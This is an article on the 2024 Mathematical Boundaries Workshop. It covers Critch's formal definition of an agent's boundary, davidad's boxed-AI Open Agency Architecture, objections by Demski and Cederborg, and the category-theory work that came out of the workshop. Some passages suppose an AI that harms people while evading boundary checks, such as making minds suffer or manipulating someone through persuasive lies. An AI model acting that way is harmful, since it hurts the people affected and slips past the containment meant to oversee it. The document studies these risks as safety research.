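# The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop of April 2024

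## What «boundaries» means in AI safety and why a definition was wanted

The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop met in Berkeley, California, in April 2024 to look for a mathematical definition of an agent's «boundary». Participants included category theorists (mathematicians who study how structures compose) and artificial life researchers. Chris Lakin, Evan Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri organised it, hoping that "do not violate the boundaries of humans" could become a formal safety requirement for AI systems.

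The term comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who published a series of posts about it on the forum LessWrong in 2022. The guillemets mark a technical sense of the word. For Critch, a boundary is an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical space or an abstract one, such as cyberspace. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) lists his examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, the separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, one side affects the other mostly through what lies between them. Critch warned that he did not mean just any constraint or social norm. A request that colleagues not phone after six o'clock, for example, is a boundary in the everyday sense but not in his.

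Much theoretical work on AI safety starts from people's preferences, usually expressed as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. Critch wanted to start from boundaries instead. In a passage that Lakin's compilation reproduces, he explains that he avoids writing that humans "prefer" some boundary to be respected, because he regards boundaries as more fundamental than preferences and better suited to a good working relationship between humanity and AI. He gives his reason in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the post that contains the mathematics. Observers with different values can check whether a boundary is intact, since the definition uses only information and causation, whereas a wish that the human species continue may look like one arbitrary taste among many. Critch conjectured that, for this reason, colonies of living systems tend to develop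 standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. He pointed to the Belmont Report, the American ethics code for research on human subjects, as an example of a powerful non-human institution (science) adopting respect for autonomy as a rule.

He labelled the conjecture speculation, though he suspected there was a theorem behind it. The argument has a gap, because two observers can agree that a boundary is intact and still disagree about whether it deserves protection. An objective measure therefore makes the norm easier to state but doesn't give anyone a motive to follow it.

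### The mathematics of Part 3a

The definition needs three ideas from probability theory. Two quantities X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third quantity Z if someone who knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z). For example, two thermometers in the same room tend to agree, but if their errors are unrelated, someone who knows the true temperature can't use one reading to better guess the other.

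*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information measures the same reduction when a third quantity, Z, is already known. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables such that, given their values, what is inside the blanket is independent of what is outside.

Critch describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He models the world as a Markov chain, which means that time advances in separate steps and that the complete state of the world at one step, Wₜ, fixes the probabilities for the next. The past matters only through the present. He then splits Wₜ into four components:

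- the viscera V, which is the inside of the system;
- the active boundary A, made up of the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, which one can read as the system's actions;
- the passive boundary P, made up of the features that the environment mainly controls, which one can read as its perceptions;
- the environment E, which is everything else.

The four components are abbreviated VAPE, after their initials. Together they fully describe the world, with nothing counted twice. They need not be separate regions of space.

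If the boundary were perfect, the environment at one step would have no direct effect on the viscera or the active boundary at the next, and the viscera would have no direct effect on the environment or the passive boundary. Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines two measures of leakage. Infiltration is information that gets from the environment to the active boundary and viscera without passing through the boundary:

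Infil(ϕ) := Agg_{t≥0} Mut_{W^ω∼ϕ}((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ ∣ (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfiltration is the same thing in the outward direction:

Exfil(ϕ) := Agg_{t≥0} Mut_{W^ω∼ϕ}((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ ∣ (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Here Mut is conditional mutual information, ϕ is a probability distribution over entire histories of the world, and Agg combines the values from all the time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. The first formula measures how much the present environment helps to predict the next state of the inside when the present states of the inside and the boundary are already known. The separation is perfect when both quantities are zero.

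The following example of infiltration does not come from Critch's post. The environment at each step is a fresh fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the boundary is inert. If the viscera copy the environment directly, so that Vₜ₊₁ = Eₜ, seeing the copy removes all of an observer's uncertainty about the toss, and infiltration is 1 bit per step. If the copy is wrong a quarter of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or about 0.81 bits, and infiltration falls to about 0.19 bits. If the copy is wrong half the time, it carries no information about the toss, and infiltration is zero.

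Suppose instead that the toss first reaches the passive boundary, and the viscera copy the passive boundary one step later. The inside ends up with the same information as with the perfect copy, but infiltration is zero because Pₜ is enough to predict Vₜ₊₁ and Eₜ adds nothing. The formula therefore measures the route that information takes, not the amount that arrives. Infiltration also depends on ϕ. If the coin landed on 0 in every history that ϕ allows, infiltration would again be zero, even though the direct connection would still exist.

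The indifference to amount matters for safety. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin proposed a simple rule that a boundary violation is infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. He hoped this would cover most harm an AI could actively do, with murder violating a physical boundary and mind control violating an informational one. A commenter on the post replied that it is not much comfort that an attacker can only get in through the front door. A sufficiently persuasive lie enters through the ears like any other speech, so it does not count as infiltration.

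Critch's own account of violation is richer and rests on the last part of his definition of a living system. He defines such a system as a part of the world with a boundary, active and passive, which together with its viscera makes decisions that preserve all of these properties. Critch introduces a decision rule, a function that takes the current viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, but not the environment, and returns probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. The rule's "description error" measures how far its predictions differ from what the system does, not how well the system decides. If the error is zero at every step, infiltration must also be zero, because a rule without the environment as an input has predicted the inside perfectly. On this view, survival means that the rule continues to fit, partly because of the choices it describes. A matching "situation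 rule" for the environment remains accurate only if exfiltration is small and the surroundings remain hospitable.

With decision rules in place, crossing a boundary need not violate it. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each cell opens according to its own decision rule, so neither violates the other. Conversely, his later post on alignment problems says that an AI system disrespects a boundary when it tampers with a person's perceptions in a way that diminishes the person's autonomy. Perceptions belong to the passive boundary, where tampering requires no infiltration. The two formulas therefore measure how well a boundary separates, and a different theory is needed to determine when crossing one is wrong.

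### What davidad wanted from the definition

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, had the most definite use for a formula. In December 2022 he published a safety proposal called Open Agency Architecture. The architecture keeps a superintelligent system in a box, and people take out only plans for bounded tasks over a limited time. Each plan must verifiably satisfy a list of safety criteria, one of which is that it should not violate the natural boundaries of humans. The architecture relies on what davidad called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that there are some features of possible futures, intelligible to people, that can feasibly all be held near zero, and that doing so makes it very likely that humanity survives. According to Lakin's compilation, davidad was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of the work of Critch and of Scott Garrabrant,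 another researcher on the foundations of agency.

The idea is appealing because infiltration and exfiltration are numbers that one would like to keep near zero. A verifier can check a plan against a number, but it could do little with the word "harm". davidad also liked the goal of defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings because it seemed to him far less ambitious than teaching an AI all of human values, and more natural than corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's makers.

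In a written dialogue with Lakin in February 2024, davidad said that his ultimate goal with boundaries was to formalise injunctions against harming humans, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He took this division from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. Boundaries relate fairly directly to harm and autonomy. For cooperation, he suggested that boundaries could pick out the humans in a model of the world, and that one could then define a cooperative game with those humans as players. The AI would have to treat them as players even if it could model their minds well enough to treat them as part of the environment. He added that he had not thought much about this direction. As a secondary, more technical use, he suggested that building boundaries into an AI system's modelling language might make the system more likely to represent people as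 distinct entities.

The approach was not meant to cover all of safety. Lakin suggested in the same dialogue that clean air and clean water would probably need their own specifications, and understood davidad to agree roughly. An earlier explanation of the plan, quoted in Lakin's compilation, says the approach could help prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the patient's Markov blanket and treatment would have to cross it. A commenter on the compilation imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops. Everyone starves, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. That answer depends on promises, which the formulas do not include, and the example seems to concern the range of conditions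 in which a person can live more than the edge of the person's body.

davidad later launched a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public research funder, which backs it with £59 million. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a revised thesis for the programme, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on deploying AI only through verified "gatekeepers" became less likely, so the programme moved £18 million from the training of specialised AI systems into tools for formal verification. Ammann now directs the programme, with davidad as technical advisor, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page it concentrates on those tools and on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million.

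### Open problems before the workshop

By early 2024, the people most involved with the idea could list several things the formalism lacked, some of which had already come up around a smaller workshop that February.

One was how to treat time. Critch's model has a single discrete clock for the whole world. He knew that this leaves out relativity and thought the concept useful anyway, but davidad called a global discrete clock "clearly inadequate". davidad preferred a partial order of causal precedence, in which one event comes before another if it can influence it, and two events that cannot influence each other have no order. Garrabrant wanted to remove time from the foundations of the definition altogether. In a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which he otherwise praised as his favourite reading on the forum in a year, he argued that time is itself mostly a matter of one thing screening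 off another, since the present makes the future independent of the past just as a boundary makes the inside independent of the outside. If he is right, a definition of boundaries that begins with a clock assumes part of what it ought to explain. davidad thought Garrabrant's view was better and possibly necessary, but saw that defining a boundary without any clock is even harder.

Garrabrant also objected to dividing the boundary into A and P, because some features of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could calculate how much each side controls each feature using the Shapley value, a standard game theory method for dividing credit among contributors, and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant accepted that this produces a clean division but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

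The lack of a theory of permission was more serious for davidad's purposes. In his example, a patient may consent to have a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a tumour, but an AI that only protected boundaries would stop the surgeon. The AI also needs a boundary protocol, which sets the conditions under which a crossing is allowed. Critch had the idea of such protocols, and the two cells that open up to each other are a simple instance. davidad said that Critch's full vision, if it worked out, would be strictly better than his own, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics and hoped that Critch or others at a workshop would.

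Some boundaries depend on custom. A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and davidad pointed out that one might use boundaries to formalise property rights or the sovereignty of a town, but that law and culture decide where those boundaries lie, and do so differently in different places. Bodily boundaries can be unclear too. The same reader asked when a fetus or baby acquires a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide. These problems bear on Critch's main argument for boundaries, which is that observers can agree on them without agreeing on values. His own examples include a fence and a national border. The claim of objectivity is plausible for a cell, but it is hard to see how information theory could distinguish the owner's yard from the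 neighbour's if both families crossed the fence freely.

### Whether a Markov blanket can follow a moving agent

Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* raised a more basic objection in November 2023, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. It models the world as a causal graph whose nodes are physical facts about small regions of space and time. A Markov blanket in this graph is a fixed set of nodes that separates the rest into two parts. The nodes are easy to choose for a stone, or for an agent that moves on a predictable path. But when an agent's path depends on what it sees, no fixed set of nodes contains the whole agent and nothing else. For example, a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. If the nodes inside the blanket cover both landing places, they include a good deal of air, and if they leave one out, they sometimes miss the grasshopper.

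Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes does not help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone observes the outcome. Once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent. One could instead give the graph a node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it happens to be, but building that graph requires having already located the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to make possible.

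John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that the argument applies only to what he called structural Markov blankets, which consist of nodes in a given graph. Under the general definition, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent given its value, and a random variable can be a complicated function of the physical state. "The temperature at the surface of the grasshopper" is such a variable. It has a value whichever way the grasshopper jumps, although the place to measure it changes. Demski accepted the point, marked his post as no longer endorsed, and later amended the title to say that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets unless the blankets are non-causal.

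The rest of the exchange under Demski's post makes it fairly clear that this reply requires somebody to specify the function that follows the agent around, and there is no simple recipe for it in terms of the underlying physics. Wentworth conceded that the naive version of the theory lacks a piece related to the agent's location. Demski also worried about causation. A blanket made of nodes in a causal graph inherits the graph's arrows, which show which influences run inwards and which run outwards, but an arbitrary random variable has no arrows. Critch needs them because the difference between action and perception depends on the direction of influence. Eisenstat, by Demski's account, was only somewhat satisfied and wanted to know how much of this one could recover.

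Critch's formalism is less vulnerable to the objection than the title of Demski's post suggests. A later commenter observed that Critch defines the boundary at each step as a function of the state of the world, so it can be in different places in different histories. His condition is also approximate, whereas a true Markov blanket requires exact independence. But his formulas take as inputs the functions that divide the world into V, A, P and E. Infiltration and exfiltration measure how good a proposed division is, but don't show how to find one. Lakin suggested causal discovery, which uses statistical methods to infer from data which variables influence which. He had asked a member of the Causal Incentives group, which studies agents using causal models, whether it could detect agents in the real world, and got the impression that the answer was "possibly".

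## How the workshop was organised, who came and what they did

The Berkeley workshop was the second in about two months. The first, the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, met in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024 to work out what boundaries might be useful for.

### The February workshop

Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, invited applications from people who knew some existing way of distinguishing an agent from its environment. His examples were formal computer security, active inference (a theory on which organisms perceive and act so as to minimise surprise), embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells in the body. Eight people had already agreed to come, and he wanted four to six more. He set them five questions:

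1. How can boundaries help with safety?
2. What, formally, is a boundary protocol, which sets out when crossing a boundary is allowed?
3. Critch's formalisation depends on physical time. How can one generalise it to "logical time"?
4. Which fields already have theories and working examples of this kind of boundary?
5. Which empirical projects would soonest help to verify and implement safety methods based on boundaries?

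The second and third matched gaps that davidad had pointed out in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue with Lakin published shortly before the workshop. Lakin started the dialogue because he was planning both workshops and wanted to know more precisely what davidad hoped to get from the idea.

The most practical proposal in Lakin's call was to use cryptography and formal methods to put a boundary around critical infrastructure, so that only the processes that need to read or write a particular piece of memory hold the keys to it. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. A computer is a much easier case than a human being, because the engineer decides where the boundary lies and which crossings to permit.

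Thirteen people attended. Besides Lakin, Miyazono and Baltieri, Lakin lists davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Tushant Jha (known as TJ), Allison Duettmann, Alex Zhu, Jeff Beck, Adam Goldstein and Lisa Thiergart. The attendees included most of the people whose disagreements the previous section described. The Foresight Institute, the Long Term Future Fund and a donor named Blake Borgeson paid for the event.

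The organisers intended the workshop to lead directly to projects. In a funding request, Lakin (2023) divided the people he needed into "chefs", such as davidad, Critch and Garrabrant, who had thought about boundaries for a long time, and "cooks", who had time to take on something new. The chefs would choose research directions and hand projects to the cooks. He suggested $40,000 to pay four cooks for a month each, so that work could begin without waiting for funders.

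### A second workshop and its budget

By 13 January 2024, four weeks before the Austin meeting, Lakin had written that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding already, and that he would now rather raise money for a second workshop, which davidad had asked him to plan. It would be larger, last five days and take place in April at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. He was seeking up to $93,392 but thought $75,000 was more likely.

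In February Scott Alexander, who runs a grants programme through his blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), gave the project $40,000. Lakin had applied for the money mainly as a seed fund and had offered to return it if the first workshop produced no interesting projects. Most of it went to the second workshop instead, and he later gave $10,100 of what was left to three people. If the grant paid for nothing else, about $29,900 went to the workshop, or two-fifths of the $75,000 he had expected to need. Lakin offers detailed accounts on request.

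The aim had also narrowed since February, when the participants were exploring what one might want to do with boundaries. Miyazono said afterwards that in April the organisers wanted mathematical design decisions that would lead to a concrete model, one opinionated enough to be useful. He saw that this raised the question of what it should be useful for. Lakin gave the goal as developing the mathematics further, "ultimately for application in real-world scenarios", which also leaves that question open. The answer matters because a model for checking an AI's plans needs a precise test for violations, while a model for biology might need only to find where an organism ends.

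### Who came to Berkeley

To suit the new aim, the organisers invited people with a stronger mathematical background who seemed likely, from their training and past conversations, to approach a problem by formalising it. Many came from the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley that works on applied category theory, which uses the mathematics of composition to describe how systems are built from parts. A participant named Sophie mentions these colleagues in *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a Topos Institute blog post that came out of the workshop. Brendan Fong, a co-founder of the institute, also took part, as did Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl, who both gave talks.

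A complete list of participants is hard to find, and it is unclear whether Critch or Garrabrant came. Miyazono estimated that about 40% of participants would normally go to applied category theory conferences, another 40% to artificial life conferences, and the remaining 20% to events that, like this workshop, cross disciplines or sit at the edge of academia. Few participants had also been at the February workshop. The organisers had intended more overlap, but many people were unavailable. davidad, who had asked for the workshop, could not attend.

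His absence mattered more than most participants' would have, because without his practical aim there was less to stop the mathematicians from choosing problems for their mathematical interest. Miyazono did not put it this way, but he thought the change of people naturally led to a change of approach.

Category theorists and AI safety researchers had already met at an earlier Topos workshop, "Finding the Right Abstractions for Healthy Systems". It brought together 24 researchers, mainly from those two fields, according to *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023). In March 2024, a grant from Miyazono's organisation, Atlas Computing, supported a visit by Topos researchers to Oxford's computer science department to discuss systems theory, according to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024). Miyazono had recently founded Atlas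 Computing to develop davidad's Open Agency Architecture, after six years at the technology company Protocol Labs, where davidad was on his team.

### From Thursday to Sunday

On Thursday 11 April, Lakin announced that the workshop was running for five days that week and invited a few guests for Sunday morning. Miyazono counted four days, starting on Thursday, and neither of them explained the difference. The sessions Miyazono described probably ran from 11 to 14 April.

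The timetable set aside the mornings for a talk and a small-group session, and the afternoons for another small-group session and a longer discussion. It broke down on the first day, when Biehl's talk interested people enough that they went on discussing it until lunch. Two groups met that afternoon. One looked for a way to specify a thing through the wholes in which it takes part, the reverse of the usual procedure in applied category theory, which builds wholes out of parts. (One might similarly describe a heart by what it does in a body, without listing its tissues.)

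The other group worked on gliders. A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and it moves one square diagonally every four steps. The group wanted to treat gliders as closed dynamical systems that are non-deterministic or possibilistic, meaning that one tracks which states can occur without assigning them probabilities. The rules of the game are deterministic, but what happens to a glider depends on what it runs into, so a description of the glider alone can only list the possible next states. Gliders also make a good test case for boundaries because they raise the difficulty of Demski's grasshopper in a world with simple laws. The pattern persists while the cells that make it up change.

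On Friday morning Virgo spoke about control theory, particularly the good regulator theorem, which concerns what an agent needs to keep its world in a good state. The participants liked the talk so much that they agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. One group chose formal definitions for the words Virgo had used. Another tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

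Saturday was mainly for writing. The organisers had learned in February that people need a long block of time and some support to get anything written at a workshop. A small group also discussed nondeterminism. By Sunday some participants were leaving and visitors were arriving, and most people just talked.

At least four pieces of writing came out of these days:

- Sophie's post for the Topos Institute, from the Friday session on the vocabulary of Virgo's talk;
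- a blog post by a participant named Kevin, from the Saturday session on nondeterminism;
- a write-up by Biehl, from the Friday session on requisite variety;
- an earlier write-up by Biehl, which Miyazono did not connect with a particular session.

Miyazono circulated the write-ups before he had read them, and warned people not to expect him to answer questions about their contents.

### Miyazono's assessment

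Miyazono said he had not expected to do so much of the moderating, since the organisers had hoped that davidad would be there. He knew he lacked the background to contribute mathematics, but had thought he could make proposals for others to improve until the group settled on something. Other people were far better at finding a starting point that everyone accepted, and Baltieri and Fong took over. Miyazono called it hubris to have believed that he knew enough mathematics even to moderate.

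In the Topos Institute post, Sophie attributed the difficulty to participants in Berkeley using basic words in different senses without noticing, and advised the next workshop's organisers to fix the meanings in advance. This fits with the other diagnosis, since choosing those meanings is a mathematical task and a moderator would need to know the field to do it.

He was also interested in a problem that davidad's programme at ARIA might raise. Suppose researchers have two large collections of scientific models, each internally consistent. One might describe a person as tissue and the other as a body moving about a room. If someone specifies a boundary violation in the first, such as a cut through the skin, it should be possible to identify the same violation in the second with confidence. Safety rules would then still hold when translated from one model to another, which matters if an AI's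 model of the world will combine the work of many scientists.

Miyazono thought this made the open problems more concrete, but he warned that pursuing it could lead well away from VAPE, Critch's four-part division of the world. Critch's formulas apply within a single model, whereas a theory of translation would have to define when boundaries in two models are the same boundary. Someone could solve either problem and make little progress on the other.

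Among the ideas Miyazono took away was a possible definition of an agent. On this view, a model is a compressed description of the environment that loses little information. An agent is a model whose description grows with the amount of the universe one considers, unless one attributes a goal to it. For example, a list of a chess player's right move in every position would be enormous, but "it tries to win" covers most of it. The definition does not specify where the agent's body ends, so it would supplement a theory of boundaries rather than replace one.

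He, Baltieri and Fong discussed a further workshop, perhaps alongside a conference that most participants would attend anyway. Such a conference was hard to find because the participants came from a mixture of fields, which had also made the conversations interesting. Miyazono was looking for ways to fund work on the open problems. He was unsure how much of the organising he would do himself, and admitted he had said the same before both earlier workshops.

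### Grants and later meetings

Lakin made three grants from the leftover ACX money. On 1 June 2024 he gave Thomas Cederborg $3,000 for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries. On 20 July he gave Baltieri $3,000 to travel from Japan to ILIAD, an AI alignment conference, and on 9 September he gave TJ $4,100 for a project that he was not sure he could name.

Cederborg's grant led to an argument, published that September, about what any membrane (a boundary around an agent) must do to protect a person from a clever AI. He imagines a man called Steve whose membrane is perfect. Nothing the AI does changes what Steve does or experiences, and the AI learns nothing about what is inside him. In Critch's terms, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The AI can still hurt Steve by creating minds that he would care about and making them suffer without his knowledge. It does not need to look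 inside him to choose the minds, because someone who knew Steve before the AI existed could supply the information.

Cederborg's main point is that patching such holes cannot be enough, because a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find holes that no human designer could think of. The membrane must therefore stop the AI from coming to want to hurt him, and it can only do so if it covers the moment when the AI adopts preferences about Steve. Cederborg calls this the extended membrane feature and presents it as necessary but far from sufficient. A designer can reject a proposal that clearly lacks it, but a proposal that has it may still be terrible.

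The argument applies to an autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each. Extending each person's membrane around everything they care about could not protect everyone, since two people may want incompatible things done with the same historical monument. Giving each person a say over preferences about themselves creates no such clash. davidad's boxed AI, whose plans people check first, is a different case, but the first half of the argument still applies to some extent. If the system that searches for plans has a reason to harm someone, a zero on Critch's measures gives little assurance that the plan is harmless.

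Cederborg makes a related objection to ideas from davidad and Critch. davidad had proposed limiting negotiations over an AI's actions to Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards than if the AI did not exist. Cederborg imagines two people who regard each other as heretics and who both find it intolerable for a powerful AI to exist without punishing heretics. No action satisfies both, so among billions of people no action would be permitted. He argues that the same example refutes Critch's suggestion that boundaries could supply a fallback arrangement that everyone might be taken to have agreed to. The objection is strong against a rule that requires literal unanimity and counts every preference, including a wish to have others punished, but it would be weaker against a rule that ignored preferences about how other people are treated.

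Virgo and Biehl later took part in a panel at a workshop in Kyoto, where some of the questions from Berkeley came up again. On 18–20 September 2024 the Topos Institute hosted a workshop on active inference and category theory, which Emmett Shear funded and Sophie Libkind and David Spivak organised. According to Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* (2024), the ten participants included Goldstein and Zhu, who had been at the February boundaries workshop, and they discussed topics ranging from toy models of active inference to governance and identity. The institute does not describe the meeting as a continuation of the boundaries workshops.

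## The attempt to agree on what a system is

After Virgo's talk on Friday morning, a small group wrote down every key word and symbol he had used, to separate the ideas he cared about from his incidental choices of notation. One entry was the formula h: E × A → E × A. Virgo was thinking of E and A as sets, which one can read as the possible states of an environment and an agent. E × A is then the set of all pairs of these states, and h is a function that maps each pair to a pair.

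Other people in the room had different mathematics in mind, according to the Topos Institute post about the session. (Its author, Sophie, is very probably Sophie Libkind, a category theorist who later helped write up the theory the group used.) Kevin was thinking of fibrations, which attach a collection of dependent objects to each mathematical object. Someone called David was thinking of polynomial functors, which can describe a system by listing its possible outputs and, for each output, the inputs it can accept at that moment. The choice of mathematics can change which statements about a system are true. For example, if h is a function, each pair of states has exactly one successor, but in mathematics built for probability, the same arrow could assign probabilities to several successors.

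Sophie found the resulting conversations "fraught and halting". She considers negotiating the meanings of words the heart of doing mathematics about things one cares about, but at a workshop on boundaries she wanted to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation" rather than "system" and "dynamics". The participants had to discuss the basic words first because a boundary separates a system from something else.

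She calls fixing the meanings in advance an ontological commitment, which is a group's agreement to use its vocabulary in one consistent sense for a particular purpose. Participants could revise a definition if they had a proof that it had to change, or at least stronger grounds than a vague feeling.

### Interfaces, systems and interactions

The group based its own proposal on double categorical systems theory, the work of the mathematician David Jaz Myers. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) later set out a fuller version.

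Category theory studies objects joined by arrows. An arrow from X to Y followed by one from Y to Z gives an arrow from X to Z. In an operad, an arrow can start from several objects at once, much as a recipe combines several ingredients, and mathematicians often call the objects "types". An algebra for an operad supplies a collection of actual things for each type and, for each arrow, a rule for combining them. The proposal uses this machinery to define four terms, which two water tanks joined by a pipe can illustrate:

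- An *interface* is a type. Each tank's interface has one input, the flow of water into the tank, and one output, the amount of water it holds.
- A *system* is an object over an interface, meaning one of the things that the algebra supplies for that type. A sound tank and a leaky tank are different systems with the same interface.
- An *interaction* is an arrow (a morphism, in the language of category theory) from one or more interfaces to another. The pipe is an interaction. Suppose that each minute it carries a quarter of the difference between the two amounts from the fuller tank to the emptier one.
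- *Systems interacting* are a composite, the single larger system that results from applying an interaction to particular systems.

Suppose φ is an interaction from the interfaces s₁, …, sₙ to the interface t, and each Sᵢ is a system with interface sᵢ. The composite is Sys(φ)(S₁, …, Sₙ), a system with interface t. If the tanks start with 100 and 60 litres, they hold 90 and 70 after one minute, 85 and 75 after two, and approach 80 litres each. The description of the pipe does not depend on the kind of tank at either end, so it stays the same if a leaky tank replaces a sound one.

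Each tank is an open dynamical system. Topos Institute's *Symbolic presentations of dynamical systems* (2023) defines one by its possible states, inputs and outputs, a rule for how the state changes, and a rule for what the system outputs in each state. The joined tanks form a closed system because they have no external inputs or outputs.

The word "double" refers to a second kind of arrow, which compares systems instead of connecting them. For instance, adding the amounts in the two joined tanks gives a map from them to a simpler system, a single number that stays at 160. Libkind and Myers also count trajectories, steady states and simulations as maps. Earlier work with operads could compare only systems that had the same interface, and another tradition assumed that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs. The newer theory has neither restriction. This helps with boundaries,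 given Garrabrant's objection that some features of a boundary seem to belong to both sides or to neither.

### What the proposal left undefined

The post lists four ideas from Virgo's talk that still needed definitions: state space, forward-closed subspaces (sets of states that a system never leaves), time, and part of a system.

The group wanted a state space so that it could sort states into classes that the dynamics do not preserve. For example, an engineer might label a state "high" when the left tank holds more than 87 litres. At 100 litres the next state is also high, but at 90 it is not, so the label alone does not determine the next label. The comparison maps cannot express such a label because they have to agree with the dynamics. A boundary violation is likely to be this kind of label. A person's skin may be intact now and cut a moment later, and a safety rule has to tell those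 states apart.

"Part" is missing for a different reason. Once the pipe has joined the tanks, the composite is just another system, and the four definitions don't specify which pieces it came from. The Thursday group that tried to specify things through the wholes they take part in was working on the reverse problem. *Behavioral mereology* (2019), an earlier account of this kind by category theorists, treats a whole as the context in which a constraint on one part passes to another. For example, if the joined tanks hold 160 litres in total, finding 90 in the left one guarantees 70 in the right. That account is a plausible starting point for the missing definition, though the Thursday group may have had something else in mind.

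The proposal does not define a boundary or a violation either. Defining a boundary as an interface would make the safety problem disappear. One of Libkind and Myers's basic ideas is that all of a system's interactions with its environment take place through its interface, so infiltration, in Critch's sense, would always be zero. Half a chair and the air beside it could also count as a system with an interface, although nobody thinks they have a boundary worth protecting. To be useful to Critch, the theory would need a way to describe an interface that leaks.

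Sophie called the proposal "heretically synthetic", meaning that it specifies how systems fit together without saying what they are made of. She named two alternatives. One was to keep the general scheme but restrict interfaces to those of directed wiring diagrams, in which one system's output feeds another's input. The other was polynomial functors.

Directed wiring diagrams would suit Critch's division of a boundary into actions and perceptions, but their foundations would include the feature Garrabrant objected to. Undirected diagrams connect systems through a shared quantity, such as the water pressure where two pipes meet, and neither side has to be the sender. In *Stateful Lenses*, Lynch (2024) proposed that systems of both kinds fit inside a single mathematical structure, but described the work as a well-motivated conjecture, so a group that needed definitions within four days would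 have had to choose between directed and undirected diagrams.

It is unclear how much a commitment this abstract would have helped. Libkind and Myers think that people working on different problems should not have to agree on what a system is, and their framework leaves the answer to each user. Two participants could accept all four definitions and still disagree about whether a system has states. The concrete alternatives would have settled more, but they might have excluded the systems that some participants had come to discuss.

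### Why gliders are difficult

Another Thursday group discussed gliders, which are moving patterns. Describing them requires an account of parts, which the proposal lacks. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* explains the difficulty in terms close to Critch's. It is undated but is probably the earlier of his two write-ups from the workshop.

Biehl begins with the obvious approach, which is to divide the whole Game of Life into two machines that exchange signals. One has internal states V, and the other, the environment, has states E. The glider's machine sends actions A to the environment and receives perceptions P from it:

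ν: P × V → V and α: V → A for the glider,

η: E × A → E and β: E → P for the environment.

Here ν and η give the next states, and α and β give the outputs. The two machines should reproduce the game exactly when wired together, but Biehl gives two reasons why they cannot.

One difficulty is that a collision can create or destroy a glider, so the division into two machines would have to appear and disappear too.

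The other is that no function of the whole grid, f: X → V, can always return the state of a particular glider. Biehl describes a grid that contains two gliders, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. After seventeen steps, the first will have become exactly what the second is now, four squares further along the diagonal and one step on in its cycle of shapes. On this description, the two count as the same glider, so the present grid contains two different states of it, and a function can return only one.

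Biehl's example is a problem for Wentworth's variable that follows the grasshopper around and for Critch's boundary. Both are functions of the present state of the world, and in the example the present state does not determine which pattern to follow. A function of the grid's history might work, since an observer who remembered where the first glider started could keep track of it. But that function would still have no value when the glider has not yet formed or no longer exists.

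Biehl thinks the problem matters for safety because organisms and computers also exist for a limited time, move about and help to maintain themselves. Glider-like patterns are their closest known analogue in formally well-defined systems. Some also grow or replicate, though none he knows of does everything an organism does. A proof about how people and AI systems interact ought to use a model that allows for such changes. The most promising approach he mentions is mathematics in which the wiring between systems can change over time, but he says it needs more work before it can deal with systems that appear, disappear, grow or replicate.

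### Possible futures and probable ones

Two of the workshop's small groups dealt with nondeterminism, in which a system's update rule can allow more than one next state. A deterministic rule gives a single next state, a possibilistic rule gives a set of possible next states, and a probabilistic rule gives each possible state a probability. For a water tank valve that sometimes sticks, a possibilistic rule would give open and shut as the possible states a minute from now, while a probabilistic rule might give open a probability of 0.9 and shut a probability of 0.1.

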